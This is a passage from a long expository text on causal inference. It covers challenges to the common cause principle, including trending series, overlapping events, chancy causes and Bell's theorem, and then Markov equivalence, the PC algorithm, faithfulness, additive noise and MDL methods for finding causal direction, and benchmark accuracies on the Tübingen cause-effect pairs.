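The philosopher Daniel Steel accepts that the data are non-stationary but concludes that Sober's case is a genuine counterexample to the unrestricted version of the principle. He relies on a theorem that two variables can be independent within each of two populations but dependent once the populations are pooled. Suppose that in any year of an early century each quantity is above its long-run average with probability 0.1, independently of the other, and that in a later century the probability is 0.9. With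 the centuries pooled, each quantity is above average half the time, so both would be above average with probability 0.25 if they were independent. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41. Steel regards this as a real probabilistic dependence with no common cause, and he holds that the principle does not apply to non-stationary series.

The calculation is the same as for the theatre troupe, with the century in place of the tainted food. San Pedro makes a similar point about Sober's own figures. If the year is one of the last four, both quantities are certain to be above average, so the date screens them off from each other. But he admits that he cannot make sense of a date as a cause. He suggests that such correlations are "purely formal" and need no causal explanation, because all we learn from them is that both quantities have changed with time.

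This defence may exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the illnesses in the troupe also form a time series. An actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow, and one who recovers may be immune afterwards. If the principle applies only to independent draws from a fixed distribution, it may not apply to the examples that made it plausible.

This worry seems somewhat overstated, since the estimate does not require independent draws. Illnesses that last a few days make neighbouring nights dependent, but because they end, the proportion of nights on which both actors are ill will stabilise over several years. The dependence means only that more nights are needed. A steady trend is different because the early values never come back. If immunity built up over the years, it would produce such a trend and cause the same trouble in the troupe's records as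 in Sober's.

Arntzenius, in the older entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the principle can be kept for trending quantities if it is applied to the chances of moving from one value to the next. Given last year's bread price, this year's bread price is independent of this year's sea level, so the principle is satisfied without a common cause of the two trends. In practice, one can compare yearly changes instead of levels. In Sober's figures the correlation then drops from 0.99 to 0.47, and the remaining correlation comes entirely from the fifth year, because the sea level rises by exactly 1 in all the other years.

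Sober also rejects a weaker principle that avoids his original counterexample, using cases from evolutionary biology in which species resemble each other without having inherited the resemblance from a common ancestor. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with the claim that it makes no practical difference. He restates the principle of the common cause as a fallible rule about evidence: a correlation is a reason to suspect a causal connection, but it may have another source.

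Nonsense correlations can arise without a steady trend. A random walk, which takes each step up or down by chance, has no overall direction, but a single walk often wanders far from its starting point and stays away for a long time. Two independent walks can therefore look closely related. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner (2017), in *Yule's "nonsense correlation" solved!*, proved this for two independent Wiener processes, the continuous counterpart of random walks, by calculating exactly how much their sample correlation varies. The correlation does not converge to zero as the walks get longer. If one could run the same pair of walks thousands of times and compare their positions at the thousandth step, the two positions would be independent, but a historical record contains only one run.

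### Coincidences found by searching

Some published correlations are between two quantities that both trend over time, and people usually find them by searching through many pairs. The Economics Committee Newsletter lists a few examples, including a correlation of 0.94 between the number of honey-producing bee colonies in the United States and the marriage rate in Vermont.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of series, so 1,000 series contain 499,500 pairs. Even if the series were independent and free of trends, a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand would pick out about 500 of those pairs. If the series had trends, the number would be far higher.

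Pairs that match by luck, like the coins that matched on every toss, are not really dependent, so they are not exceptions to the principle. Most of these matches will disappear in fresh data, but fresh data are a weaker check on trending series, because two quantities that have fallen together for ten years may well keep falling for another five. One has to remove the trends first and then check whether what remains still matches.

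### Events that overlap

Suppose a dart lands at random on a board where region A covers 10% of the area and lies entirely inside region B, which covers 20%. Every dart that hits A also hits B, so the probability of hitting both is 0.10, five times the 0.02 that independence would give. The throw is a common cause of both events, but it doesn't screen them off from each other, and if the landing point is truly random, nothing earlier does either.

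The obvious reply is that hitting A and hitting B are not distinct events, and the common cause principle seems to need distinct events. The philosopher David Lewis needed the same restriction for his theory of causation. For example, typing "Lew" does not cause one to type "Lewis", because it is part of typing "Lewis".

"Distinct" is hard to define exactly. If A and B overlap almost completely, they seem insufficiently distinct even if neither contains the other. Yet we can draw any two dependent events as overlapping regions in a diagram of all possible outcomes, where area represents probability. If overlap in such a diagram disqualified them, the principle would apply to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves this problem open.

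Arntzenius gives a version without a dartboard. An object can be in one of four states, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to the next state, with probability 1/2 each. If many such objects start in state 1, then after one step half are still in state 1 and half are in state 2. An object has property A if it is in state 2 or 3, and property B if it is in state 2 or 4. Half the objects now have both properties and the other half have neither, so A and B are perfectly correlated, although every object had the same past.

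The defender has to say that A and B are artificial groupings that share a state. That is reasonable here, but as with sums and differences, the defender has no general rule for telling artificial quantities from natural ones.

In data analysis, variables usually overlap because of how someone computed them. Suppose a firm's revenue and costs are independent and have equal variance. Profit is revenue minus costs, so revenue and profit have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71. No market force is needed to explain this correlation, because profit is calculated from revenue.

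Some laws of physics also link distinct quantities at a single moment. Maxwell's equations imply that the total electric flux through a closed surface is proportional to the charge inside it. According to Arntzenius, this link must hold even at the beginning of the universe, if there was one, when there was no earlier time at which a common cause could have occurred.

### Chance causes with paired effects

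The next cases violate determinism, which Allen and colleagues assumed when they derived screening off. A 2 kg brick falls on a hard edge and breaks in two. Let A be the event that the left piece weighs 1.2 kg and B the event that the right piece weighs 0.8 kg. Since the masses add up to 2 kg, each event happens exactly when the other does. If the position of the crack is pure chance and A has probability 0.1, then A and B occur together with probability 0.1, instead of the 0.01 they would have if they were independent.

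Nothing in the brick's past can screen off A from B unless it determines where the brick will break. If A has probability r given an earlier cause C, then B also has probability r given C, and so does A and B occurring together. Screening off would require r = r², which is true only when r is 0 or 1.

A defender of the common cause principle can reply that tiny flaws and the angle of impact determine where a real brick breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that classical physics contains no processes that combine chance with conservation laws. Quantum mechanics does, on interpretations in which measurement results are truly random. In Bas van Fraassen's example, an atom emits two particles whose directions are random but must balance each other because momentum is conserved.

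San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The Principle of Common Cause and Indeterminism*, argue that such examples prove less than philosophers have thought. The problem arises because the correlation is perfect. If the atom broke into three pieces, momentum would still be conserved, but the direction of one piece would no longer fix that of another. The argument from r = r² would then not apply, and a chancy common cause might screen off the directions of any two pieces, though it need not.

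Nancy Cartwright gives an example that doesn't depend on conservation laws. A factory uses a process that makes a sewage-treatment chemical 80% of the time, purely by chance. The process releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical, and only then. When the process is running, the factory therefore produces both substances with probability 0.8, while independence would require 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In one telling, the factory's managers use screening off to defend themselves. They argue that if their process caused the pollution, the pollutant would be independent of the chemical whenever the process was running, and it isn't. This is a bad argument because, by stipulation, the process causes both.

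The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This objection matters if the principle is a generalisation about how our world works, because Cartwright then needs a real factory as a counterexample. If the principle is instead a truth about the concept of causation, a coherent imaginary example is enough to refute it.

A chemist would probably look for a further variable, such as whether the reaction started. If it did, both substances are certain to appear, so the dependence disappears once we condition on that variable. Cartwright excludes any such variable by assuming that the description is complete. San Pedro and Suárez point out that researchers can rarely justify that assumption. But they add that a variable that screens off the dependence mathematically, like the stagehand's C, may not represent a real cause.

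Even if the factory existed, it would count only against the quantitative part of the principle. The chemical and the pollutant would still have a common cause, but conditioning on it would not make them independent. Cartwright therefore keeps common causes and weakens the probability conditions. Wesley Salmon also allowed common causes that do not screen off their effects from each other. Van Fraassen gives up the whole principle.

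### Entangled particles

Quantum experiments come much closer to the factory that Glymour asked for. A source sends one particle of a pair to each of two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses one of two directions in which to measure its particle's spin, and gets a result of +1 or −1. The first laboratory's directions are a and a′, and the second's are b and b′. E(a, b) is the average, over many pairs, of the product of the two results when the laboratories choose a and b. It is 1 if the results always agree and −1 if they always differ.

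In the 1960s the physicist John Bell proved that common causes can account for only some patterns of such results. The version that experimenters usually test is named CHSH, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. It concerns the quantity

S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

Let λ be everything in the particles' shared past that might influence the results. For a given λ, write α and α′ for the first laboratory's average results in its two directions, and β and β′ for the second's. All four lie between −1 and 1. If λ screens off the two results from each other, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so for that λ

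S = α(β + β′) + α′(β − β′)

Since α and α′ are at most 1 in absolute value, |S| is at most |β + β′| + |β − β′|. That sum is twice the larger of |β| and |β′|, so it cannot exceed 2. The average of S over λ is therefore also at most 2 in absolute value.

For particles in the singlet state, quantum theory predicts that E is minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose the first laboratory measures at 0° and 90°, and the second at 45° and −45°. Three of the four pairs of directions are 45° apart, so E is −1/√2 for each. The fourth pair is 135° apart, so its E is +1/√2. Then S = −4/√2 = −2√2, or about 2.83 in size, the largest value that quantum theory allows. Experiments have confirmed that S exceeds 2 in size.

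The same result is easier to picture if each particle leaves the source with instructions that fix its answer for each direction. Suppose the answers are required to differ for the pairs (a, b), (a, b′) and (a′, b) and to agree for (a′, b′). If the answer for a differs from the answers for both b and b′, then b and b′ have the same answer. If the answer for a′ also differs from the answer for b, it must differ from the answer for b′ too, so the fourth requirement fails. Any set of instructions can therefore meet at most three of the four requirements. If the laboratories choose their directions at random, the results meet the requirement for the chosen pair at most 75% of the time, whereas with entangled particles they do so about 85% of the time.

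The derivation uses three assumptions, which Arntzenius sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. Given λ, the result in one laboratory does not depend on which direction the other laboratory chooses. This is locality, and it is why α appears without any mention of b or b′.
2. The distribution of λ does not depend on the directions chosen. Otherwise the four averages in S would come from different mixtures of λ and one could not combine them.
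3. Given λ, neither result depends on the other, which is screening off.

Dropping the first assumption means accepting influences between distant places, apparently faster than light. Dropping the second means accepting that the particles' past is coordinated with choices the experimenters have not yet made. Arntzenius finds both so implausible that he thinks the third assumption, which is a version of the common cause principle, must be dropped instead.

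Hofer-Szabó and colleagues disagree, arguing that Reichenbach only required some common cause for each correlation, so each pair of directions might have its own instead of sharing a single λ. Arntzenius replies that it is hard to see how these separate causes could all exist without combining into a single λ. According to the newer entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separate common causes are possible under weak versions of the first two assumptions but not under stronger ones. Since the stronger versions concern hidden causes that nobody has observed, the entry concludes that the experiments are not strictly empirical evidence against the principle.

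A related dispute concerns relativity. In *Stochastic Einstein Locality Revisited*, Butterfield (2007) maintains that the quantum correlations violate a probabilistic form of the principle that influences travel no faster than light, even if, as some argue, they do not violate the common cause principle.

Adding an arrow to the causal graph from one laboratory to the other, or from the future to the past, can reproduce the correlations. But nobody can use entangled particles to send a message, so the strengths of the arrows would have to be set so that the extra influence never shows up in either laboratory's own results. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that every classical causal model of these experiments needs such fine-tuning, which causal researchers generally consider a defect.

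They propose keeping the qualitative part of the principle and revising the quantitative part. As before, if two quantum systems are correlated, one influences the other or they have a common cause. The proposal changes the mathematical condition for A to be the complete common cause of B and C. The quantum version has the same structure as their classical derivation, with a unitary evolution (the reversible kind that quantum theory assigns to an isolated system) in place of a deterministic function. It includes two background systems, one that can influence only B and one that can influence only C.

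This requirement leads to an equation that looks like ordinary screening off:

ρ(BC | A) = ρ(B | A) ρ(C | A)

Here each ρ is an operator that describes how the later systems depend on A, and it replaces the conditional probability in the classical equation. The classical condition is a special case. The revision keeps the idea that dependence needs a causal explanation, but it gives up the claim that there is always some fact λ, which one could in principle write down, that makes the two measurement results independent when we condition on it.

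### The principle with its conditions

With these restrictions, the principle applies to two variables that are dependent in a single stable distribution, where neither overlaps with the other or is defined in terms of it. Either one causes the other, they have a common cause, or the distribution describes a group whose selection depends on both. If common causes are the only source of the dependence, the variables are independent given all of those causes, except where quantum entanglement or a chance process produces the effects as a pair.

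The last exception hardly matters for ordinary data, because hospital records and bread prices contain no detectable trace of entanglement. Someone studying a factory like Cartwright's would find that the chemical and the pollutant stayed dependent with the process held fixed, and would look for a further common cause that didn't exist. The search would waste time, but the original conclusion that the process causes the pollution would still be correct.

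Definitional overlap is common and fairly easy to catch by checking how each variable was computed. Trends and searches through many pairs are also common sources of dependence. Comparing changes instead of levels addresses trends, and testing the surviving pairs on new data addresses searches.

Selection is the hardest to deal with because the people who would reveal it are missing from the data. In the school's records, musical and sporting talent will be just as dependent after a hundred years of admissions as after one. To explain the dependence, we need information about the rejected applicants.

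## Why one dependence fits several causal structures

Suppose a researcher has ruled out selection, trends and overlapping definitions, and has enough data to know the joint distribution of X and Y exactly. By the common cause principle, X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. She cannot tell which from the distribution alone, as an example with two coins shows.

Let X and Y be fair coin flips, coded 1 for heads and 0 for tails, that agree with probability 0.8. Then both are heads with probability 0.4, both are tails with probability 0.4, and each of the two mismatches has probability 0.1. Several different causal structures would produce these same probabilities.

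One machine tosses X and copies the result to Y, making a mistake 20% of the time. Two heads then have probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as required, and the other outcomes work out in the same way. Another machine tosses Y and copies it to X, again with 20% mistakes. A third tosses a coin that nobody sees and copies it separately to X and to Y, with probability e of a mistake each time. X and Y agree if both copies are right or both are wrong, so e has to satisfy

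(1 − e)² + e² = 0.8

The solution is e = (1 − √0.6)/2, or about 0.113.

Now suppose someone reaches into the machine and sets one of the coins to heads by hand:

| Machine | p(Y = 1) after do(X = 1) | p(X = 1) after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Y copies X | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X copies Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both copy a hidden coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Y copies X, it keeps copying whatever X shows. In the other two machines, X does not affect Y, so Y remains a fair coin. Someone who had only watched a billion tosses would know the 0.8 to about four decimal places but could not tell which row was correct. Two experiments, one on each coin, would identify the correct row.

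In mixed cases, a hidden coin influences both X and Y, and X also influences Y. The probability that Y comes up heads after do(X = 1) can then be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. On half of all tosses, X comes up heads without intervention, so forcing it to heads changes nothing, and these tosses contribute the 0.4 already in the records. On the other half, X would have come up tails, and the records don't show how Y would have landed if X had been heads. These tosses contribute between 0 and 0.5. The data therefore exclude probabilities outside this range, but leave open whether X has any effect on Y.

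Selection can produce the same distribution. If the two coins are independent, and a clerk records every matching pair but only a quarter of the mismatched ones, the proportion of matches in the book is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The result of an experiment then depends on whether it takes place before or after selection. If someone sets X to heads before the clerk decides what to record, Y will be heads in 80% of the entries, but if they do so after the clerk has recorded the pair, Y will be heads in 50%. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) warn in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* that intervening and selecting do not generally commute.

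They also show that the problem extends beyond coins to continuous variables X and Y. For each case, let E be the rank of its Y value among all cases with the same X, on a scale from 0 to 1. These ranks are spread evenly over the scale whatever X is, so E is independent of X. X and E together determine Y, so Y is a function of X and independent noise, as a structural causal model in which X causes Y requires. The construction works whether or not X is really the cause, and ranking the X values among cases with the same Y gives an equally good model in which Y causes X.

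### Three or more variables

With a third variable, the data can rule out some structures but usually not all the wrong ones. The barometer example has the graph barometer ← pressure → storm, and its joint distribution is

p(pressure) × p(barometer | pressure) × p(storm | pressure)

The first two factors multiply to the joint probability of pressure and barometer, which we can just as well split the other way:

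p(barometer) × p(pressure | barometer) × p(storm | pressure)

In the chain barometer → pressure → storm, the barometer controls the air pressure. In this absurd model, the mercury drops on 34% of days, and the pressure falls with probability 0.79 on those days and about 0.05 on others. The model fits every record in the weather office perfectly, but it implies that forcing the mercury down would bring a storm 58% of the time, when the true figure is 28%.

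The chain storm → pressure → barometer also fits, but the collider barometer → pressure ← storm does not, because it implies that barometer drops and storms are independent, and they aren't.

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl found the general rule. Two causal graphs over the same variables imply exactly the same independences if and only if they have

1. the same links, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and
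2. the same colliders among those whose two causes have no link between them.

Such graphs are Markov equivalent. The restriction to unlinked causes is needed because if A and B both cause C, and A also causes B, then A and B are dependent whether or not C is held fixed, so the collider cannot be detected from any independence.

Applying the rule to every loop-free graph on three variables gives these totals:

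| Number of links | Graphs | Equivalence classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |

Only four of the 25 graphs are alone in their class, namely the one with no links and the three colliders whose causes are not linked. If every pair of variables is linked, six graphs fit, one for each possible causal order of the three variables.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

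These examples are not special cases. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that even a rich set of data does not usually reveal the effects of actions.

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. Observational questions are about p(y | x), such as how likely a headache is to pass in people who took aspirin. Interventional questions are about p(y | do(x)), such as how likely a headache would be to pass if everyone took aspirin. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it. A structural causal model determines the answers to all three, and the answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) relates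 the lower two levels by describing observation of a system as an empty intervention on it.

For a given model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model of the same variables that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. Someone with only lower-level data could then work out the higher-level answers. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this almost never happens. To make "almost never" exact, they treat models that agree on every counterfactual as a single point in a region of ordinary many-dimensional space. The points at which any level collapses have zero volume in that region, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over it has zero probability of a collapse. The theorem covers models without loops in which the observed variables have finitely many values, and it allows hidden common causes.

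They prove a stronger result for the step from observing to intervening, where a collapse never happens. If some variable in the true model influences another, one can build a rival model that has the same observational distribution but in which no observed variable influences another. In the rival, a single hidden variable sets the values of all the observed variables at once, with the right probabilities.

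If no variable in the true model influences another, the rival needs an influence that does not show in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example, retold here with patients' traits. Half of all patients get a treatment and half recover, independently of treatment, so the treatment looks useless. But suppose each patient has trait A with probability 1/2 and, independently, trait B with probability 1/2. Doctors treat patients who have both traits or neither. Patients with trait A always recover. The treatment would also cure those with only trait B, but doctors never treat those patients. The records would be exactly the same, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

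Causes can still be learned from observational data despite the theorem, but something other than the data has to exclude the rivals. Bareinboim and colleagues make this point by repeating Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes-in, no causes-out". The practical question is how little causal information has to be added. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) instead measures how far one has to go beyond observation before two such rivals can be told apart.

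### Searching for a graph that fits the independences

Faithfulness is the widely used assumption that the distribution contains only the independences that the causal graph implies. The causal Markov condition is the converse, that every independence the graph implies holds in the distribution. Under both assumptions, a list of independences identifies a Markov equivalence class, which a computer can search for.

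The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard way to do this. We can apply it to the earlier example of cars whose batteries and starters fail independently, with two changes. A car with both in order now sometimes fails to start, say for lack of fuel, and there is a fourth variable, whether the driver gets to work on time. The search begins with a link between every pair of variables and proceeds as follows.

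1. The battery and the starter are independent, so the link between them goes.
2. Among cars that started, punctuality is independent of the battery and of the starter, and likewise among cars that didn't. Those two links go as well.
3. The three remaining links all meet at whether the car starts. The battery and the starter were independent without that variable being held fixed, so it must be a collider, with arrows running into it from both.
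4. If punctuality also caused the car to start, then punctuality and the battery would be unlinked causes of the same thing, and they would be independent when nothing was held fixed. They are not, so the last arrow runs from starting to punctuality.

Here the search recovers every arrow from passive data. It cannot do so for the weather office's three variables, because they contain no collider. It would remove the link between barometer and storm and leave the other two links without arrowheads.

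Trying every graph is infeasible for more than a few variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen report 29,281 loop-free graphs on five variables and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. The PC algorithm saves work by testing only small sets of neighbouring variables. Other programs score graphs by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for complexity, and search for the best one by making small improvements. The usual scores can't distinguish Markov equivalent graphs either, because those graphs fit equally well.

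Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Let X₁ be the temperature outside a house, X₂ the heating and X₃ the temperature indoors, with

X₂ := αX₁ + U₂

X₃ := βX₁ + γX₂ + U₃

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

X₃ = (β + αγ)X₁ + γU₂ + U₃

If β + αγ = 0, the weather's two effects on the indoor temperature cancel, so the indoor temperature is independent of the weather. Suppose each extra degree outside warms the house directly by one degree (β = 1) and lowers the heating by half a unit (α = −0.5), and each unit of heating warms the house by two degrees (γ = 2). The search would then find that the weather and the indoor temperature are independent, but become dependent once the heating is held fixed. A collider produces this pattern, so the search would draw an arrow from the indoor temperature to the heating, wrongly implying that turning up the heating does not warm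 the house.

Exact cancellation can arise by design. A thermostat is designed to make the indoor temperature independent of the weather, and living things regulate themselves in similar ways. The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence, since it would have probability zero if α, β and γ were drawn at random from a smooth distribution. That defence doesn't apply to a thermostat, because its settings aren't chosen at random. Strict determinism can also break faithfulness. If the battery and the starter alone determined whether a car started, then once their states were known, whether the car started would give no further information about punctuality, and the search would wrongly delete the link between the car starting and punctuality.

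Even an approximate cancellation can hide a dependence. If β is 1.05 in the heating example and every noise term has a variance of 1, the correlation between the two temperatures is about 0.02, and an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level would require roughly 7,700 observations. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists near-violations of faithfulness among the common problems with real data. Testing for independence given several continuous variables is difficult in any case, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that such tests need further assumptions when the data are finite.

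The PC algorithm also assumes that no common cause is missing from the data. Given only the records of the two actors' illnesses, it would draw a link between them, although neither illness affects the other. An extension called FCI (Fast Causal Inference) drops this assumption, but its results are less specific. For many links, it can only report that one variable may cause the other or that something hidden may cause both.

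### Time order and experiments

An easier way to narrow down the possible structures is to use the order of events. An effect cannot come before its cause, so if X was settled before Y, Y cannot have caused X. Similarly, a medical researcher can assume that nothing else in the patients' files affects their age. But time order does not exclude a hidden common cause. Falling air pressure both lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings storms, but because the mercury drops before the storm arrives, timing alone cannot rule out that barometers cause storms.

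Experiments can rule out common causes, but they assume autonomy, which was doubtful in the job-training example. When experiments are impossible, researchers can sometimes compare environments in which some mechanisms differ, an approach that is related to predicting from causes.

### Restricting the form of the mechanism

The construction with ranks showed that any pair of continuous variables has a model in each direction. It worked because the noise could enter the equation in any way. If we require the equation to have a simple form, often only one direction has a model that fits.

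Suppose the truth is Y := X + E, where X and E are independent. Predicting Y from X leaves the residual Y − X, which is just E and therefore independent of X. If X and E have equal variance, the best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which leaves the residual

R = X − Y/2 = (X − E)/2

R is uncorrelated with Y because the covariance of X − E with X + E is the variance of X minus the variance of E, and this difference is zero. Whether R is also *independent* of Y depends on the shapes of the distributions.

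If X and E are both Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, then being uncorrelated is enough to make R and Y independent. X := Y/2 + R is then a perfectly good linear model with independent Gaussian noise, and nothing in the data favours one direction over the other. The same is true for other slopes and variances. Mooij and colleagues show that if Y := αX + E, the reverse model has the slope

β = ασ²_X / (α²σ²_X + σ²_E)

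and also fits exactly.

If X and E are instead uniform between −1 and 1, Y lies between −2 and 2. When Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, and so can R. When Y is 1.8, both X and E must be at least 0.8, so X lies between 0.8 and 1 and R between −0.1 and 0.1. In general, when Y = y, R is uniform between −(1 − |y|/2) and 1 − |y|/2. The residual therefore depends on Y, because its range shrinks towards zero as Y gets more extreme. In the causal direction, the residual is uniform between −1 and 1 whatever X is. An analyst who knew that the relationship was linear and that the noise was independent of the cause could therefore tell which variable was the cause.

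Curved relationships also help identify the causal direction. In an additive noise model, Y := f(X) + E, the cause X shifts the centre of Y's distribution without changing its shape. Suppose Y is X² plus a little noise, with X symmetric around zero. A large Y can come from either a large positive or a large negative X, so the error in guessing X from Y grows with Y, and no additive noise model fits in reverse. According to Mooij and colleagues, Hoyer and others proved in 2009 that the direction can be identified this way for nearly all additive noise models, and Zhang and Hyvärinen showed that the exceptions fall into five classes. The linear Gaussian model is the best-known exception.

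The resulting procedure fits a curve for Y given X and another for X given Y, measures how strongly each set of residuals depends on its input, and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence. Mooij and colleagues proved that, with suitable methods for fitting curves and measuring dependence, this finds the correct direction as the amount of data grows, provided that an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction. They acknowledge that its use on real data rests on an empirical assumption. Y could cause X through a complicated mechanism that happens to produce data fitting an additive noise model from X to Y, but they consider this unlikely because it would require a special match between the mechanism and the distribution of Y.

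A more general version of that thought drives another family of methods. Marx and Vreeken (2021), in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect*, explain it with the altitude and temperature of cities. The physics that makes high places cold has nothing to do with how many cities people happened to build at each altitude. If p(cause) and p(effect | cause) really are unrelated, the most compact way to describe the joint distribution should be to describe those two separately. Going the other way, p(effect) and p(cause | effect) share information, and describing both wastes space. With K for the length of the shortest computer program that produces a distribution, the claim is that if X causes Y, then

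K(p(x)) + K(p(y | x)) ≤ K(p(y)) + K(p(x | y))

up to a constant. No program can calculate K in general, so every practical method replaces it with some cruder measure of length, and the result depends on which measure that is.

### Results on real pairs of causes and effects

Researchers test these methods on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, which Mooij and colleagues published with 100 pairs from 37 data sets. The collection has since grown to 108 pairs. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) describes it as the only widely accepted real-world collection of its kind. Its pairs include the horsepower and fuel consumption of cars and the age and height of people. Experts judged which variable in each pair is the cause. A method has to identify the cause from two unnamed columns of numbers, unlike a language model asked about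 the same pair in words. Guessing would be right half the time. Most evaluations give less weight to pairs that resemble one another.

In the original tests, the additive noise method was among the best, with 63% of its answers correct, give or take 10 points. Its scores were somewhat better at ranking pairs, with a 0.74 probability of placing a randomly chosen X → Y pair above a randomly chosen Y → X pair, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Mooij and colleagues concluded that some methods give information about direction, but said they needed more pairs to be sure.

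Later papers report results that vary widely, partly because they test methods differently. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) left out nine pairs with discrete values and tuned the settings of the competing methods. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) used 98 data sets and allowed its tests to leave the direction undecided. When the two versions of its method produced a direction, it was correct about 70% of the time. Counting all the data sets, they were correct on 66.3% and 54.1%.

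*One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026), a preliminary working paper, reran several methods for inferring causal direction on about a hundred pairs of variables, without tuning the methods and requiring an answer for every pair. Their weighted accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 77.2%. The best was SLOPE, which looks for the direction in which a few fitted curves give the shorter description. Its published accuracy was 82.4%, but that figure excluded pairs for which it gave no answer.

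Stienstra also tried a much cruder method, which was to sort the Y values by X, compress them with an ordinary file compressor, do the same with X and Y swapped, and see which compressed better. This scored 74.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.2% to 84.7%. That interval contains the scores of most methods in the comparison, so small differences in rank mean very little.

It is also unclear what the successful methods are detecting. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, tested 17 existing methods and four versions of their own, RDMDL. On the Tübingen pairs, accuracy among the existing methods ran from 45.5% to 73.3%, with additive noise at 60.4%. They then compared some of them on artificial data, where the true mechanism is known. These are the percentages of correct answers for four methods that all compare description lengths:

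| Method | Tübingen pairs | Artificial, additive noise | Artificial, multiplicative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCUBE | 58.9 | 100 | 100 |
| bQCD | 69.6 | 100 | 100 |
| SLOPE | 73.3 | 18 | 7 |
| RDMDL (default version) | 71.9 | 49 | 6 |

LCUBE identifies the causal direction perfectly on data that fit its assumptions but does little better than guessing on real pairs. SLOPE does best on the real pairs but is right only 7% of the time on the multiplicative data. The pattern SLOPE detects tends to point in the causal direction in the Tübingen collection and in the opposite direction in the artificial data, so a good score on one collection is weak evidence about another.

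One possible explanation for a method's success on the Tübingen pairs is that causes there tend to take fewer distinct values than effects, so the method could be detecting how the numbers were recorded. Brogueira and Figueiredo removed the pairs with many repeated values and found that RDMDL did no worse, so this does not explain their own result. Stienstra's compressor did less well in a similar check. With noise-free, reversible functions, it should have had nothing to detect and been right half the time, but it was right 78% of the time for one S-shaped curve and never for a cubic, because rounding the numbers interacted with the shape of the curve.

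Most recently, Blöbaum and colleagues trained a neural network on many kinds of artificial causal models so that it could infer a causal graph from a new data set in one step. On cause-effect pairs, it was more accurate than the other networks trained this way. The network also relies on assumptions, which come from its artificial training data instead of the explicit restriction on mechanisms used in other methods.

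Inferring a whole causal graph is harder than inferring the causal direction between two variables. On 14 real and partly artificial data sets, Blöbaum and colleagues measured F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect graph would score 1. Their network averaged 0.531, and the best of its 18 competitors averaged 0.516.

Even a perfect score on the Tübingen pairs would not show that a method can detect a hidden common cause, because everyone agrees in advance that one member of each pair causes the other. Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which X caused Y and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both. The compressor found the direction in 88.6% of the causal pairs. In the other pairs, where neither variable caused the other, its answers split evenly between the two directions. Its scores were much weaker for those pairs,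 which might serve as a warning, but SLOPE's confidence was just as high for them as for the causal pairs. Mooij and colleagues point out that researchers in epidemiology and economics often know which way an effect would have to run. They need to find out whether the effect exists or a hidden common cause explains the dependence.

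## When a correlation keeps its predictive value and when it loses it

A forecaster who only wants to predict storms does not need to know which causal graph is right. Every graph that fits the weather records gives the same probability of a storm after the barometer drops, about 0.58, and this figure stays correct as long as the weather and the barometer behave as before. The causal structure matters once either changes.

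### Prediction in a fixed setting

Let C be a worker's exposure to dust, Y the severity of a lung disease and S a score for coughing, each expressed as a difference from its average. C has variance 1, and

Y := C + U₁

S := Y + U₂

where U₁ has variance 1 and U₂ has variance 0.25. All three of C, U₁ and U₂ are independent and Gaussian. The error of a predictor is the average squared difference between its prediction and Y.

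From C alone, the best prediction of Y is C itself. It misses U₁, so its error is 1. With S as well, there are two pieces of evidence about Y, one off by noise of variance 1 and the other by noise of variance 0.25. The best predictor weights them in inverse proportion to those variances, 1 to 4:

0.2C + 0.8S

This prediction differs from Y by 0.2U₁ − 0.8U₂, so its error is 0.04 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.2. It gives coughing four times the weight of dust, although coughing does not cause the disease.

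The predictor with the lowest squared error is the average of Y given all the features. Adding a feature can't raise the lowest achievable error, because a predictor doesn't have to use it. A cause of Y, an effect of Y, or another effect of one of Y's causes can each reduce the error if it carries information about Y that the other features lack.

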